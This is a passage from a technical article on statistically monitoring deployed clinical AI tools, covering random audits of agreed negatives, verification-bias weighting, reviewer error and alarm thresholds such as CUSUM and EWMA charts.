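Correcting only the cases where two methods disagree can never lower their apparent agreement, and the FDA points out that even settling those cases by coin flip would raise it. Unbiased estimates require a definitive check of at least some of the cases where the methods agree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, finds that statisticians typically advise against correcting only the disagreements. Some laboratories follow this advice. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* reports that a third test matched the new system in 55 of 86 discordant results, but leaves the original results unchanged.

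### Northwell's 99.2%

Northwell Health, a network of 19 hospitals and 20 imaging centres in New York, reviews all disagreements between its radiologists and an Aidoc lung-clot detector. Carey's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* describes the programme's use on 32,501 CT pulmonary angiograms, scans of the lung arteries, from September 2021 to February 2023. Radiologists, who could see the AI's result, had to enter "yes" or "no" for a clot in a fixed field of the report. A text-analysis program compared the field with the written report, and staff checked any mismatch by hand, which should have removed most label errors. Experts then settled the disagreements with the AI, and Northwell amended patients' reports where necessary.

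The results later appeared in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports that the AI and the radiologists agreed on 97.8% of scans. Thoracic radiologists reviewed the disagreements and sided with the original radiologist in 88.7% of them. They did so in 85.6% of the cases where only the AI had flagged a clot and in 89.8% of those where only the radiologist had. The AI had missed 15% of the confirmed clots. The radiologists, working with the AI, had a reported sensitivity of 99.2%.

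We can roughly reconstruct the last figure from these percentages. Carey reports 708 disagreements. The overall share of 88.7% implies that only the AI flagged the scan in about 185 of them and only the radiologist reported a clot in the other 523. The reviewers therefore confirmed about 27 clots that only the AI had found and 470 that only the radiologist had found. If 470 is 15% of all confirmed clots, the total is about 3,130. The radiologists missed about 27 of these, which gives a sensitivity of 99.1%, nearly the published figure.

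The published sensitivity counts only the misses that the AI caught. It assumes that the roughly 29,200 scans called negative by both the AI and the radiologists contained no clots, but nobody adjudicated those scans. How much this matters depends on how often the radiologists also overlooked the clots that the AI missed, so the table uses several rates. The 9% comes from *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, in which the AI ran on old scans and found 694 clots, 60 of which radiologists had missed. The 19% comes from *Implementation of Quality Assurance*, a hospital project in which the AI found 20 missed clots among 103 positive scans.

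| Share of the AI's misses that radiologists also overlooked | Shared misses | Radiologists' sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.1% |
| 1%, as for the clots that the AI flagged at Northwell | 5 | 99.0% |
| 9% | 45 | 97.7% |
| 19% | 113 | 95.7% |

The 1% rate is almost certainly too low for clots that the AI missed, because nothing prompted radiologists to look at them again and they were probably harder to see. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second reader missed 45 cancers, 32 of which the AI had also missed as first reader. If shared misses made up the same proportion of the radiologists' misses at Northwell, there would be about 66 of them and the radiologists' sensitivity would be 97%. The radiologists were probably very good, but the data cannot distinguish a sensitivity of 99% from one of 96%.

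Adjudication is another source of uncertainty. In the paper, the AI was right in 11.3% of the disagreements, or about 80 cases. At a conference in 2024, the team had reported 23%, or about 163 cases, from the same number of scans. Iversen does not explain the difference. According to the conference figures, the AI alone had found 3% of the 3,137 clots, which would put the radiologists' sensitivity at 97% before allowing for clots that both missed. Shlomit Goldberg-Stein, who presented the conference results, said the work was not a study of diagnostic accuracy, and it is safer not to read it as one.

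A small audit would have made the claim much stronger. If experts had read 1,000 randomly chosen scans from the 29,200 and found no clot, that would have shown that the rate of shared misses was probably below 0.3% and the radiologists' sensitivity probably at least 96%.

### How large a random audit has to be

At the example hospital, a random audit of the agreed negatives has to find 4 bleeds among 1,809 scans. If experts review n of N scans and k of the N contain a missed bleed, then, to a close approximation:

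Chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − n/N)^k

Reviewing 100 scans gives a 1 − (1 − 100/1,809)⁴, or about 20%, chance of finding at least one bleed. A 95% chance requires about 950 reviews, more than half of the month's agreed negatives. At three minutes a scan, a radiologist would spend about 48 hours on those reviews and find two bleeds on average.

An audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the AI misses few bleeds. After 100 reviews without a missed bleed, the month could still plausibly contain about 50 shared misses, which would put the AI's sensitivity near 60%. Repeating the audit every month helps more than doing one large audit. A hospital that reviews 100 scans a month has a 93% chance of finding at least one shared miss within a year, although it will probably find only two or three of the year's 48.

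Having more readers examine each scan reduces hidden errors but does not eliminate them. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, two radiologists and three AI products examined 3,902 head CTs. Experts adjudicated the 385 scans on which at least one of the five had suspected a bleed, and confirmed 176 bleeds, including eight that both radiologists had missed. Without the AI products, the study would have counted those eight patients as having no bleed. Other bleeds may remain hidden among the 3,517 scans that all five called negative, because nobody checked them.

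### The Indian retinopathy audit

An eye-screening programme in southern India has used random audits for years. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) evaluated ARDA, a system from Google and its sister company Verily that checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. It had screened more than 600,000 patients in Tamil Nadu. About once a quarter, the team drew roughly 400 images at random from all uses of the system, regardless of ARDA's result. Three ophthalmologists from a pool of 20 in the United States graded each image and tried to resolve any disagreements.

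The published results cover 4,537 patients at 45 sites run by the largest partner, Aravind Eye Hospitals, between January 2019 and July 2023. For severe or proliferative retinopathy, the stages most likely to cause blindness, ARDA had a sensitivity of 97.0% (95% confidence interval 92.6% to 99.2%), a specificity of 96.4% and a positive predictive value of 50.7%. Of the 146 such patients the graders found, ARDA graded four as having only moderate disease but still referred them, because the programme refers anyone at that stage or above. For a broader category that adds swelling of the central retina, sensitivity was 95.9%, and 3.7% of these patients were not referred.

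This sensitivity estimate is much better supported than Northwell's, because graders also examined images that ARDA had classified as healthy. Every use was equally likely to be selected, so the team could calculate the rates directly. But most of the graders' work was on healthy eyes, since 83% of the gradable images showed no retinopathy.

Brant and colleagues report that no patient with severe disease in the audit missed a referral, but with 146 such patients the true miss rate could be as high as 2%. They estimate that the programme has referred at least 22,200 people with severe disease, so a 2% miss rate would mean that another 450 or so were not referred. The team also excluded images on which the three graders could not agree. Those were presumably among the hardest, so ARDA may do somewhat worse on the full range of patients. Graders who see only a photograph also can't find disease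 outside its field of view.

Brant and colleagues pool four and a half years of data into one result, which gives little information about change over time. The 146 severe cases average about eight a quarter, so one extra miss would lower a quarter's sensitivity by about 12 percentage points. The audit could therefore confirm that ARDA works well in general but would be slow to show that it had begun to fail.

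### Verification bias and how weighting removes it

A hospital can compromise by checking all the AI's positive results and only some of the negatives, but sensitivity calculated from the checked cases alone will be badly wrong. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) defines partial verification bias as occurring when the test result influences who gets the definitive check. According to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, dropping the unchecked patients makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low.

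Suppose that experts at the example hospital read all 185 scans that the AI flagged and a random tenth of the 1,815 that it did not. On average, they find all 90 bleeds in the first group and one of the ten in the second:

| | Scans checked | Calculated from checked scans alone | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeds the AI flagged | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Bleeds the AI missed | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Healthy patients the AI flagged | 95 | 95 | 95 |
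| Healthy patients it left unflagged | 180.5 | 180.5 | 1,805 |
| Sensitivity | | 99% | 90% |
| Specificity | | 66% | 95% |

The remedy is to divide each reviewed case by its chance of selection:

Estimated total = sum over the reviewed cases of (1 / chance of selection)

A flagged scan was certain to be selected, so it has a weight of 1. An unflagged scan had a one-in-ten chance of selection, so it has a weight of 10, representing itself and nine similar scans that nobody read. The hospital adds up the weights separately for each row of the table and calculates sensitivity and specificity from the totals.

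*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) tested this approach in 162 simulated scenarios for algorithms that search patient records. Reviewers checked every positive result and a sample of the negatives. Estimates that ignored the sampling were substantially biased, except for positive predictive value, which was unaffected because every positive was reviewed. Accounting for the sampling removed nearly all the bias, leaving estimates of sensitivity about half a percentage point too high.

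The weights are correct only if the hospital knows how cases entered the sample. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) reports simulations in which weighting recovered the true figures when the selection probabilities were right. But a radiologist might add to the random sample a few scans that worried her. Those scans are more likely than average to contain a missed bleed, so if the hospital gives each of them a weight of ten, it will greatly overestimate the AI's misses. The hospital should review these scans but leave them out of the calculation unless the random draw also picked them.

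A hospital can also fill in the missing diagnoses with a statistical model. *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria*, a study of screening children for rheumatic heart disease, gave a full heart ultrasound to every child who screened positive and a random sample of those who screened negative. The team predicted each remaining child's diagnosis from the screening result, age, sex, weight and school class, and repeated this 70 times to reflect the uncertainty. This method uses more information than simple weighting but depends on the prediction model being right.

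Sometimes the sample of negatives is too small for any correction to help much. In *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings*, reviewers read only 2.2% of the negative cases in a collection of 5,042 CT scans, because reading them all was not feasible. Extrapolating to the whole collection could have raised the estimated specificity to 99.8%, but the number of missed clots remained uncertain.

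### Giving risky cases a better chance of selection

A weighted sample does not have to treat all agreed negatives alike. Suppose that 209 of the example hospital's 1,809 have an AI score between 0.25 and the cut-off of 0.50, and the other 1,600 have a lower score. Suppose also that three of the four shared misses are in the smaller group, which is plausible because the AI was less certain there. With 100 reviews to spend, the hospital could divide them in several ways:

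| Scans reviewed | Chance of finding a shared miss | Typical error in the estimated number of shared misses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 20% | 8 |
| 50 near the cut-off, 50 from the rest | 58% | 6 |
| 90 near the cut-off, 10 from the rest | 82% | 13 |
| 100 near the cut-off | 86% | No valid estimate of the total |

A sample chosen to find as many errors as possible gives a poor estimate of the total number of errors. If experts review only 10 of the 1,600 low-scoring scans, a single bleed found there would count as 160 in the estimate. If they review none, the hospital learns nothing about bleeds that the AI confidently missed. These may well be the main concern after a change of scanner, since a model can be confidently wrong about images unlike those in its training data.

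Dividing the reviews equally between the groups is better in both respects than taking a simple random sample, but the typical error is still 6, which is larger than the true number of shared misses, 4. If the experts found one bleed near the cut-off and none elsewhere, its weight would be 209/50, or 4.2, and the AI's estimated sensitivity would be 90 / (96 + 4.2), or 90%. Without weights, one bleed in 100 reviews would suggest 18 shared misses and a sensitivity of 79%.

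In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) combine stratified sampling with importance sampling. They divide cases into groups, allocate reviews in proportion to each group's size, and give cases with more suspicious scores a higher chance of selection within each group. On a standard handwritten-digit dataset where the model was wrong 1% of the time, estimates from 100 labels chosen this way had about one-ninth the squared error of estimates from a random sample.

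The gain depends on how well the scores predict errors. On a small set of breast-tumour measurements, choosing 50 cases by score alone was slightly worse than choosing at random, while the combined method reduced squared error by about 40%. On a set of digits, the score alone did better than the combined method. The experiments cover overall error rates, and Marsigli and Lopez de Haro assume that every label they obtain is correct. Neither condition holds when a hospital wants to estimate its AI's sensitivity from radiologists' opinions.

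Besides choosing cases by score, the hospital could oversample scans from a new scanner, scans for which a second AI gives a different result, or patient groups in which a miss would do the most harm. Whatever rule it uses, it needs to record each scan's chance of selection when it draws the sample, because reconstructing it later is often impossible.

### Errors that clinicians report

Reports from clinicians cost little and can arrive the same day. They can also reveal problems that no one anticipated when planning the sample, such as the AI repeatedly mistaking a surgical clip for a bleed. But clinicians report only the errors they notice and have time to describe. The hospital does not know the chance that an error will lead to a report, so it cannot weight the reports to estimate the AI's error rate.

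*Implementation of Quality Assurance* indicates how many errors this leaves out. Before the hospital introduced systematic checks, staff knew of only a few anecdotal cases in which a radiologist had overlooked the AI's alert and missed a clot. The retrospective run found the 20 missed clots in just 912 scans from two months. At least one disagreement between the AI and a report had gone unnoticed for more than two weeks.

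Asking about successes as well as failures makes the feedback less one-sided. At a 2024 Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) webinar, Walter Wiggins of Greensboro Radiology said that his team also asks radiologists about correct AI flags, especially for findings they might have missed. This helps show what the AI contributes, but the feedback still can't be used to calculate an error rate. If reports of missed bleeds double in a month, the AI may have become worse, or a department meeting may have reminded people to file reports.

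### How far to trust the reviewers

All these calculations treat the expert's answer as correct, but qualified readers disagree about the same image. In a random check of chest X-ray reports, *AI-Based CXR First Reading* found a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 (1 is perfect agreement) between experts and the radiologists who first reported the images. *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* measured one grader against another on Indian retinal photographs and found a sensitivity of 90.0% and a specificity of 96.1%. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), routine graders in Thailand identified only 74% of the patients who needed a referral according to a panel of specialists.

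A specificity of 96.1% is too low for an audit of agreed negatives. If a single reviewer with the Indian graders' error rates read 950 of these scans at the example hospital, they would report about 37 false bleeds along with the two real ones. Weighting magnifies such errors. In the sample with 50 scans from each score group, one false bleed among the low-scoring scans would add 32 shared misses to the estimate. Radiologists reading head CTs may well be more specific than this, but the final verdict has to be right on at least 99.8% of patients without a bleed to keep the number of false bleeds below the four real ones.

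A second reviewer can therefore remove most of the false bleeds by re-reading only the 39 apparent misses. If the second reviewer does not know the first one's answer, and their errors are independent, the number of false bleeds falls from 37 to one or two. This does not recover the bleeds that the first reviewer missed. Having three people read all 950 scans and vote would raise sensitivity from 90% to 97%, but it takes 2,850 readings and still leaves about four false bleeds. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since a faint or ambiguous bleed is difficult for everyone, so the true benefit of both schemes is smaller.

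The heart-screening study used a workable compromise, in which at least two members of a seven-person panel read each ultrasound without knowing the screening result and a third resolved any disagreement. LungIMPACT suggests that even expert review can be too generous to clinicians. Some patients were later diagnosed with cancer after a reader had dismissed their AI finding, but the investigators knew of only a few cases in which a review had established a definite error by the reader.

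Some cases remain unclear however many experts review them. In a study summarised by the manufacturer Aidoc, reviewers re-read 32 scans on which its AI had flagged a lung clot that the report did not mention. They confirmed 17 clots, rejected nine and called six "questionably positive". The AI was right in 53% of these cases if the six are counted as errors, and in 72% if they are counted as clots. Leaving out unclear cases, as *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* did with equivocal scans, makes the result look more certain than it is. As with ambiguous reports, the hospital can instead calculate its figures both ways, which the FDA also suggests for unclear test results.

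Clerical errors also matter when real errors are rare. In *Diagnostic accuracy of the international classification of disease "I26" code*, reviewers read the reports of 6,448 scans and recorded 472 as showing a lung clot. In 31 of these, the reviewers had read the report correctly, but the online form changed "no" to "yes" when they scrolled down the page. The investigators found the fault only because they had also run a text-search program and checked where its results differed from the reviewers'.

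Reviewers who know the earlier answers may simply repeat them. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, the first reviewer worked for the AI's vendor and saw the original report, the AI's findings and a heatmap of the suspicious areas. Hospital radiologists then reviewed only the cases this reviewer judged important. This saves time and can find missed disease, but the vendor's reviewer decides which of the AI's findings the hospital radiologists see.

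Hiding the AI's answer from reviewers in a random audit is not enough if they know they are reading agreed negatives, scans on which both the AI and a colleague found nothing. After 300 normal scans, they may stop looking carefully. To reduce this risk, the hospital can mix the audit scans with discordant cases in one unlabelled list. It can also include some scans with confirmed but subtle bleeds, measure how many the reviewers find, and correct the estimate accordingly.

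A realistic monthly list at the example hospital might contain the 101 discordant cases, 100 agreed negatives (50 from each score group), and 20 of the 90 agreed positives to check for false alarms that the radiologists had accepted. These 221 scans are 11% of the total. Two blinded readings of each scan, at three minutes a reading, would take about 22 hours a month, plus the time to settle disagreements. If the panel's final answers were correct, a year of such reviews would usually put the AI's sensitivity between 87% and 92%.

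## Setting alarm thresholds

A hospital that tracks its AI's error rate each month has to decide how high the rate can go before someone investigates. This is difficult because the rate also varies by chance. If the example hospital's AI has a true sensitivity of 90%, it misses 10 of the month's 100 bleeds on average. The standard error of the measured sensitivity is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points, so about 95% of monthly figures will fall between 84% and 96%. An AI that has not changed will still miss 15 or more bleeds in about one month in 14, so a single month at 85% is weak evidence that the AI has got worse.

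*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) uses two terms from industrial quality control. Common-cause variation is the scatter that any stable system produces, and special-cause variation comes from an unexpected change, such as a new treatment guideline. An alarm is meant to detect special-cause variation, but common-cause variation will sometimes trigger it. Every threshold has a false-alarm interval, the average time between alarms when nothing has changed, and a detection delay, the average time from a real change to the alarm. Raising the threshold makes false alarms less frequent but also delays the detection of real changes.

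### Fixed limits, control charts and moving averages

The simplest rule, which Guan and colleagues write as a formula, raises an alarm when a measure falls more than a set margin below its value in validation. With a margin of 5 points, the example hospital would investigate whenever sensitivity fell below 85%. An unchanged AI would trigger an alarm about once every two years. At the small hospital with five bleeds a month, a single miss would trigger one, which would happen in 41% of months even if the AI hadn't changed. In a network with 1,000 bleeds a month, the rule would almost never raise a false alarm, but it would also rarely detect a real fall to 87%.

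A Shewhart chart adjusts the alarm limit to the number of cases. Staff plot each month's result and usually investigate if it is more than three standard errors from the baseline. At the example hospital, this means more than 19 misses in a month. An unchanged AI would exceed that limit about once in 40 years, and most hospitals don't need false alarms to be that rare. If the miss rate doubled to 20%, each month would have a 54% chance of raising an alarm. Extra rules make the chart more sensitive, such as also raising an alarm after eight consecutive points on the same side of the baseline.

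Each point on a Shewhart chart stands alone, apart from such extra rules, so a run of slightly bad months can go unnoticed. An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) carries earlier results forward:

New average = λ × latest result + (1 − λ) × old average

With λ at 0.01, the latest bleed has a weight of 1% and the bleed 100 places earlier has a weight of about 0.4%. If the miss rate jumped from 10% to 20%, the average would rise to about 14% after 50 bleeds and 16% after 100. With a larger λ, the average responds faster but is noisier.

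### A CUSUM for missed bleeds

A cumulative sum chart (CUSUM) adds up evidence for one specified change. Suppose that the hospital accepts a miss rate of 10% and wants to know quickly if it reaches 20%. Assume for now that the reference labels are correct. Each bleed then changes the sum by the logarithm of how much likelier the result is at 20% than at 10%:

- A miss adds ln(0.20 / 0.10) = 0.693.
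- A detected bleed subtracts 0.118, because ln(0.80 / 0.90) = −0.118.

The sum never falls below zero. Without that floor, a good year would push the sum so far down that a real decline would take much longer to trigger an alarm. Starting from zero, five missed bleeds interspersed with three detected ones bring the sum to 5 × 0.693 − 3 × 0.118 = 3.11, enough for an alarm at a threshold of 3.

Apart from the floor, the sum falls by an average of 0.0367 per bleed at a 10% miss rate and rises by 0.0444 at 20%. For a threshold h, the standard approximations are:

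False-alarm interval ≈ (e^h − h − 1) / 0.0367

Detection delay ≈ (e^(−h) + h − 1) / 0.0444

These formulas ignore overshoot, the amount by which the sum jumps past the threshold. Because each miss adds 0.693, the overshoot is large enough to matter. A more exact calculation, which follows the sum through its possible values, gives longer times:

| Threshold | False-alarm interval, approximate | False-alarm interval, more exact | Detection delay, approximate | Detection delay, more exact |
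|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 bleeds | 185 bleeds (8 weeks) | 26 bleeds | 32 bleeds (10 days) |
| 3 | 440 bleeds | 630 bleeds (6 months) | 46 bleeds | 53 bleeds (16 days) |
| 5 | 3,900 bleeds | 5,300 bleeds (4.4 years) | 90 bleeds | 97 bleeds (29 days) |

Raising the threshold from 3 to 5 makes false alarms about eight times rarer but does not quite double the detection delay. These are averages, and the timing of false alarms varies widely. Even at a threshold of 5, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is about 20%.

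A monthly chart with its limit lowered to 17 misses has nearly the same false-alarm interval as the CUSUM with a threshold of 5, about four years. The monthly chart takes an average of 124 bleeds to detect the doubled miss rate if the change comes at the start of a month. The difference between the charts is greater if the AI suddenly stops flagging anything, because the CUSUM would raise an alarm after eight missed bleeds, or two to three days, while the monthly chart would not raise one until the end of the month. This CUSUM would take roughly three months to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85%, because it is set up to detect a larger change.

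### Which chart is fastest

Neuburger, Walker and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data*, set several charts to similar false-alarm intervals of about 10,000 patients or more and calculated how soon each would detect a rise in a clinical event rate. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% took an average of 330 patients with the CUSUM and 400 with either the EWMA or the Shewhart chart. A rise from 1% to 2% took 750 with the CUSUM, 990 with the EWMA and 1,000 with the Shewhart chart. They also report a delay of 70 patients for a CUSUM when the rate rises from 10% to 20%, but this looks too low, because the approximations above give about 110 for their settings.

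They also plotted deaths after bowel cancer surgery at a hospital with 30 such operations a month. The CUSUM raised an alarm in month 9 and the EWMA in month 12. The Shewhart chart raised one in month 13, and only because of the rule about eight consecutive points.

The order varies between studies. In simulations of unnecessary bone scans, *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* found the EWMA fastest at 5.5 quarters, followed by a CUSUM at 6.7 and the Shewhart chart at 23. The evidence therefore supports accumulating results over judging each month separately, but it does not settle whether to use an EWMA or a CUSUM. For drift in the images themselves, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* favours the CUSUM over methods based on moving windows because it detects small,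 gradual shifts better.

A Shewhart chart is easier to read than a CUSUM. Radiologists can understand a point at 17 misses without explanation, but few would know how to interpret a CUSUM of 4.2. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, discuss a more readable display for surgeons, a running total of actual deaths minus expected deaths. They found it worse than a CUSUM at detecting change and suggest that hospitals that like it also run a CUSUM in the background to generate the alarms.

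### Getting the baseline right

All these intervals depend on the baseline miss rate. If the hospital estimated a rate of 10% from 300 bleeds, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 13%. If it were 12%, the CUSUM with a threshold of 5 would raise a false alarm about once a year instead of once every four years. *Monitoring time to event in registry data using CUSUMs* (2024) describes how to measure this problem by simulation. The analyst simulates a baseline dataset, sets the threshold from it as if the estimate were exact, and runs the chart on new data from the true model. Repeating this many times shows how much the real false-alarm rate can differ from the intended one.

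Label errors can shift the baseline much further. With the imperfect label extractor described earlier, the AI appears to miss 24% of bleeds. A CUSUM set for a 10% miss rate, with a threshold of 3, would raise about three alarms a month even though the AI was working normally. The hospital therefore has to take the baseline from the same kind of labels it will use for monitoring, rather than from the manufacturer's test result.

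### Adjusting for a changing mix of patients

Suppose the AI misses 4% of obvious bleeds and 40% of faint ones, and one bleed in six is faint, so the overall miss rate is 10%. If the hospital opens a clinic for older patients with minor falls, and one bleed in three is now faint, the miss rate rises to 16% even though the AI has not changed. A plain CUSUM with a threshold of 5 would raise an alarm after about two months.

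A risk-adjusted CUSUM compares each result with what the hospital should expect for that patient. It uses odds, the chance of a miss divided by the chance of detection. A rise in the miss rate from 10% to 20% multiplies the odds by 2.25. If π is the expected chance of a miss for a particular bleed and R is the odds ratio that the chart should detect, then:

- A miss adds ln(R) − ln(1 − π + R × π).
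- A detected bleed subtracts ln(1 − π + R × π).

| Type of bleed | Expected chance of a miss | A miss adds | A detected bleed subtracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 4% | 0.762 | 0.049 |
| Average | 10% | 0.693 | 0.118 |
| Faint | 40% | 0.405 | 0.405 |

Missing an obvious bleed is stronger evidence of a fault than missing a faint one, and detecting a faint bleed is strong evidence that the AI still works. The new clinic would no longer make the sum drift steadily upward.

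The method comes from surgery. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* estimates each heart patient's risk of death from the Parsonnet score, a measure of risk calculated before the operation. Its formula gives a risk of about 2.5% at a score of 0 and 10.5% at a score of 20. No equally well-established score exists for how hard a bleed is to see, so the hospital would have to fit its own model, perhaps using the size and type of bleed given in the report.

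A risk-adjustment model can also hide a real fault. If it includes image noise as a reason to expect more misses, and a faulty scanner starts producing noisy images, the CUSUM will count the extra misses as expected. It is safer to adjust only for characteristics of the patient and the disease. Another option is to keep separate charts for different patient groups. In *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, Sibanda and Sibanda (2007) used separate charts for first-time mothers and other mothers when they monitored the condition of newborn babies.

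Because the weights differ for every patient, simple formulas no longer give the interval between false alarms. Luis and colleagues instead set each limit for their chest X-ray monitor by simulating 5,000 runs of an unchanged AI. They adjusted only for age and sex, which leaves much of the variation between patients unexplained.

Changes in clinicians' behaviour can also cause false alarms. In another simulation from their 2022 paper on models whose predictions lead to treatment, Feng and colleagues had simulated doctors trust the model more from the 200th time point onwards. A plain CUSUM of the overall error rate raised far too many false alarms. The version that tracked untreated patients at each level of predicted risk kept false alarms to the intended rate.

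### Testing again and again

A standard significance test with a 5% false alarm rate has that rate only if someone runs it once, at a time fixed in advance. If a dashboard repeats the test after every case, each repeat is another chance for a false alarm. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studied this outside medicine, with language models that score the output of other software. A 5% test repeated on a rolling window of recent results raised an alarm in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed. Of 60 alarms on streams with a real change, 16 came before the change.

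Anytime-valid tests keep their error rate however often someone checks the results. Each can be understood as a bet against the claim that the AI is still working normally. The bettor starts with £1. In the simplest version for the head CT service, each miss doubles the money and each detected bleed multiplies it by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.889. If the miss rate is 10%, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.889 = 1, so on average the bet neither gains nor loses. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of reaching £20 to one in 20, however long the bet runs.

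The logarithms of 2 and 0.889 are 0.693 and −0.118, the same steps as in the CUSUM, and the logarithm of 20 is 3.0. The bet is therefore a CUSUM with a threshold of 3 and no floor. Removing the floor makes false alarms much rarer, but it can also delay detection. After a year of normal performance, the logarithm of the stake has fallen to about −44. If the miss rate then doubled, the bettor would need more than ten months to reach £20. The hospital could start a new bet every month, but each would have its own chance of a false alarm.

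An anytime-valid test suits a question with a clear starting point, such as whether a new software version has performed worse than the agreed standard since its launch. A CUSUM with a known average time between false alarms is more practical for monitoring that continues for years.

### Separate tests for changed inputs and lost performance

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with formal tests whose error rates they know. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Their central proposal is to treat two questions as separate hypothesis tests:

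| Question | Hypothesis that the test tries to reject |
|---|---|
| Have the data changed? | The distribution is the same as before deployment |
| Has performance fallen too far? | Performance has fallen by no more than a tolerable amount, τ |

Given enough scans, a test of the first hypothesis will detect differences too small to matter to any patient. The new scanner in the earlier example would fail it immediately, even though it left accuracy unchanged. The second test allows for a tolerable loss. Dolin and colleagues also describe a version with an absolute minimum, which ignores the starting performance and checks only whether the AI still meets a required standard.

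With τ set at 5 points, the example hospital would test whether sensitivity had fallen below 85%. At the usual 5% error rate, it would need at least 22 misses in a single month to conclude that it had, which is an observed sensitivity of 78% or lower. If the true sensitivity had fallen to 80%, the chance of seeing that many misses would be only 35%.

This test cannot demonstrate sustained performance, although Dolin and colleagues say it is particularly useful for that. A month with 18 misses would pass, even though it is weak evidence of good performance. To demonstrate that sensitivity is above 85%, the hospital would have to reverse the test and start by assuming that the AI is no longer good enough. It would then need a month with at most eight misses. An AI with a true sensitivity of 90% would achieve that only about one month in three, so the hospital would usually have to pool many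 months of data to prove good performance.

The order of the tests also matters. In their scheme, the hospital tests for performance loss only after it finds a significant change in the data. This reduces the number of labels needed, but tests of the inputs and outputs alone would miss a change like the new definition of a bleed. The scheme therefore includes a labelled test of the relation between image and disease. A simpler safeguard is to run the performance chart all the time.

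### Many charts, and groups too small for any chart

A hospital that wants to protect every group of patients will soon have dozens of charts. With a case-by-case CUSUM, the interval between false alarms is counted in bleeds, so splitting the patients by sex makes each chart's false alarms rarer in calendar time. The male and female charts together produce about as many false alarms as the overall chart, and so does each further set of charts that divides the patients another way.

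Suppose a network has ten AI tools with 100 positive cases a month each. For each tool, it runs an overall CUSUM chart with a threshold of 5, plus one set of charts each for sex, age group, scanner and site. That makes 50 sets of charts, each with one false alarm every 4.4 years, or about one false alarm a month in total. To reduce the total to one every 4.4 years, the network would have to raise the threshold to about 9, which would increase the detection delay for each overall chart from 97 cases to about 185.

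Monthly charts produce more false alarms, because each chart can raise one every month. With 20 charts and a 2% chance of a false alarm on each, about a third of months would include at least one. Dolin and colleagues suggest methods that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. These methods suit a network that has enough staff to check several alarms and can accept that some will be false.

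Averages can also conceal how false alarms are distributed. *KAISEN* (2026), which audits clinical risk models by patient subgroup, tried three CUSUM thresholds in 48 simulated runs, each with a planted change:

| Threshold (multiple of normal spread) | Changes detected | Median delay | False alarms | Runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 of 48 | 0 windows | 59 | 11 |
| 6 | 40 of 48 | 1 window | 27 | 5 |
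| 8 | 38 of 48 | 2 windows | 11 | 3 |

Doubling the threshold removed four-fifths of the false alarms and lost only three detections. The detection delays cover only the changes that the chart detected. At the lowest threshold, 37 of the 48 runs had no false alarms, while the other 11 averaged more than five each. In practice, staff could learn to ignore a few charts that keep raising alarms.

In small groups, by contrast, alarms can come too late. Suppose patients under 40 have only three bleeds a month, and the AI's miss rate doubles in this group alone. The hospital's total rises from 10 misses a month to 10.3, which no overall chart will detect. A separate CUSUM for this group, with a threshold of 5, needs 97 bleeds, or 32 months, to raise an alarm, and the AI may well have been replaced by then. Even if the AI began to miss half the group's bleeds, the delay would be about six months.

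Pooling results across topics can hide a decline in one of them. In Li's experiments, when quality fell in just one topic, the pooled monitor raised no alarm at any of three sampling rates, while a monitor that tracked each topic separately detected the change at all three.

For the under-40s, the hospital could lower the threshold to 2, which would cut the delay to about 11 months, with a false alarm about every five years. Neuburger and colleagues make the same argument for rare operations, where even a small number of patients between false alarms can represent a long time. Several hospitals with the same AI could also combine their results for this group, although that would hide a fault at one of them. Otherwise, the hospital can select a larger share of these patients for expert review and accept that no statistical alarm will protect them in time.

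### Who decides how much loss is tolerable

A hospital can use statistics to calculate how long it will take to detect a miss rate of 20%, but not to decide whether 20% is the right rate to worry about. Dolin and colleagues leave τ to be chosen for each application and ask only that it reflect a clinically meaningful loss. Round numbers are common. *Bronchoscopist's perception of the quality of the single-use bronchoscope (Ambu aScope4™)* also set its CUSUM for an acceptable failure rate of 10% and an unacceptable one of 20%, although a poor score for a disposable instrument is very different from an overlooked bleed.

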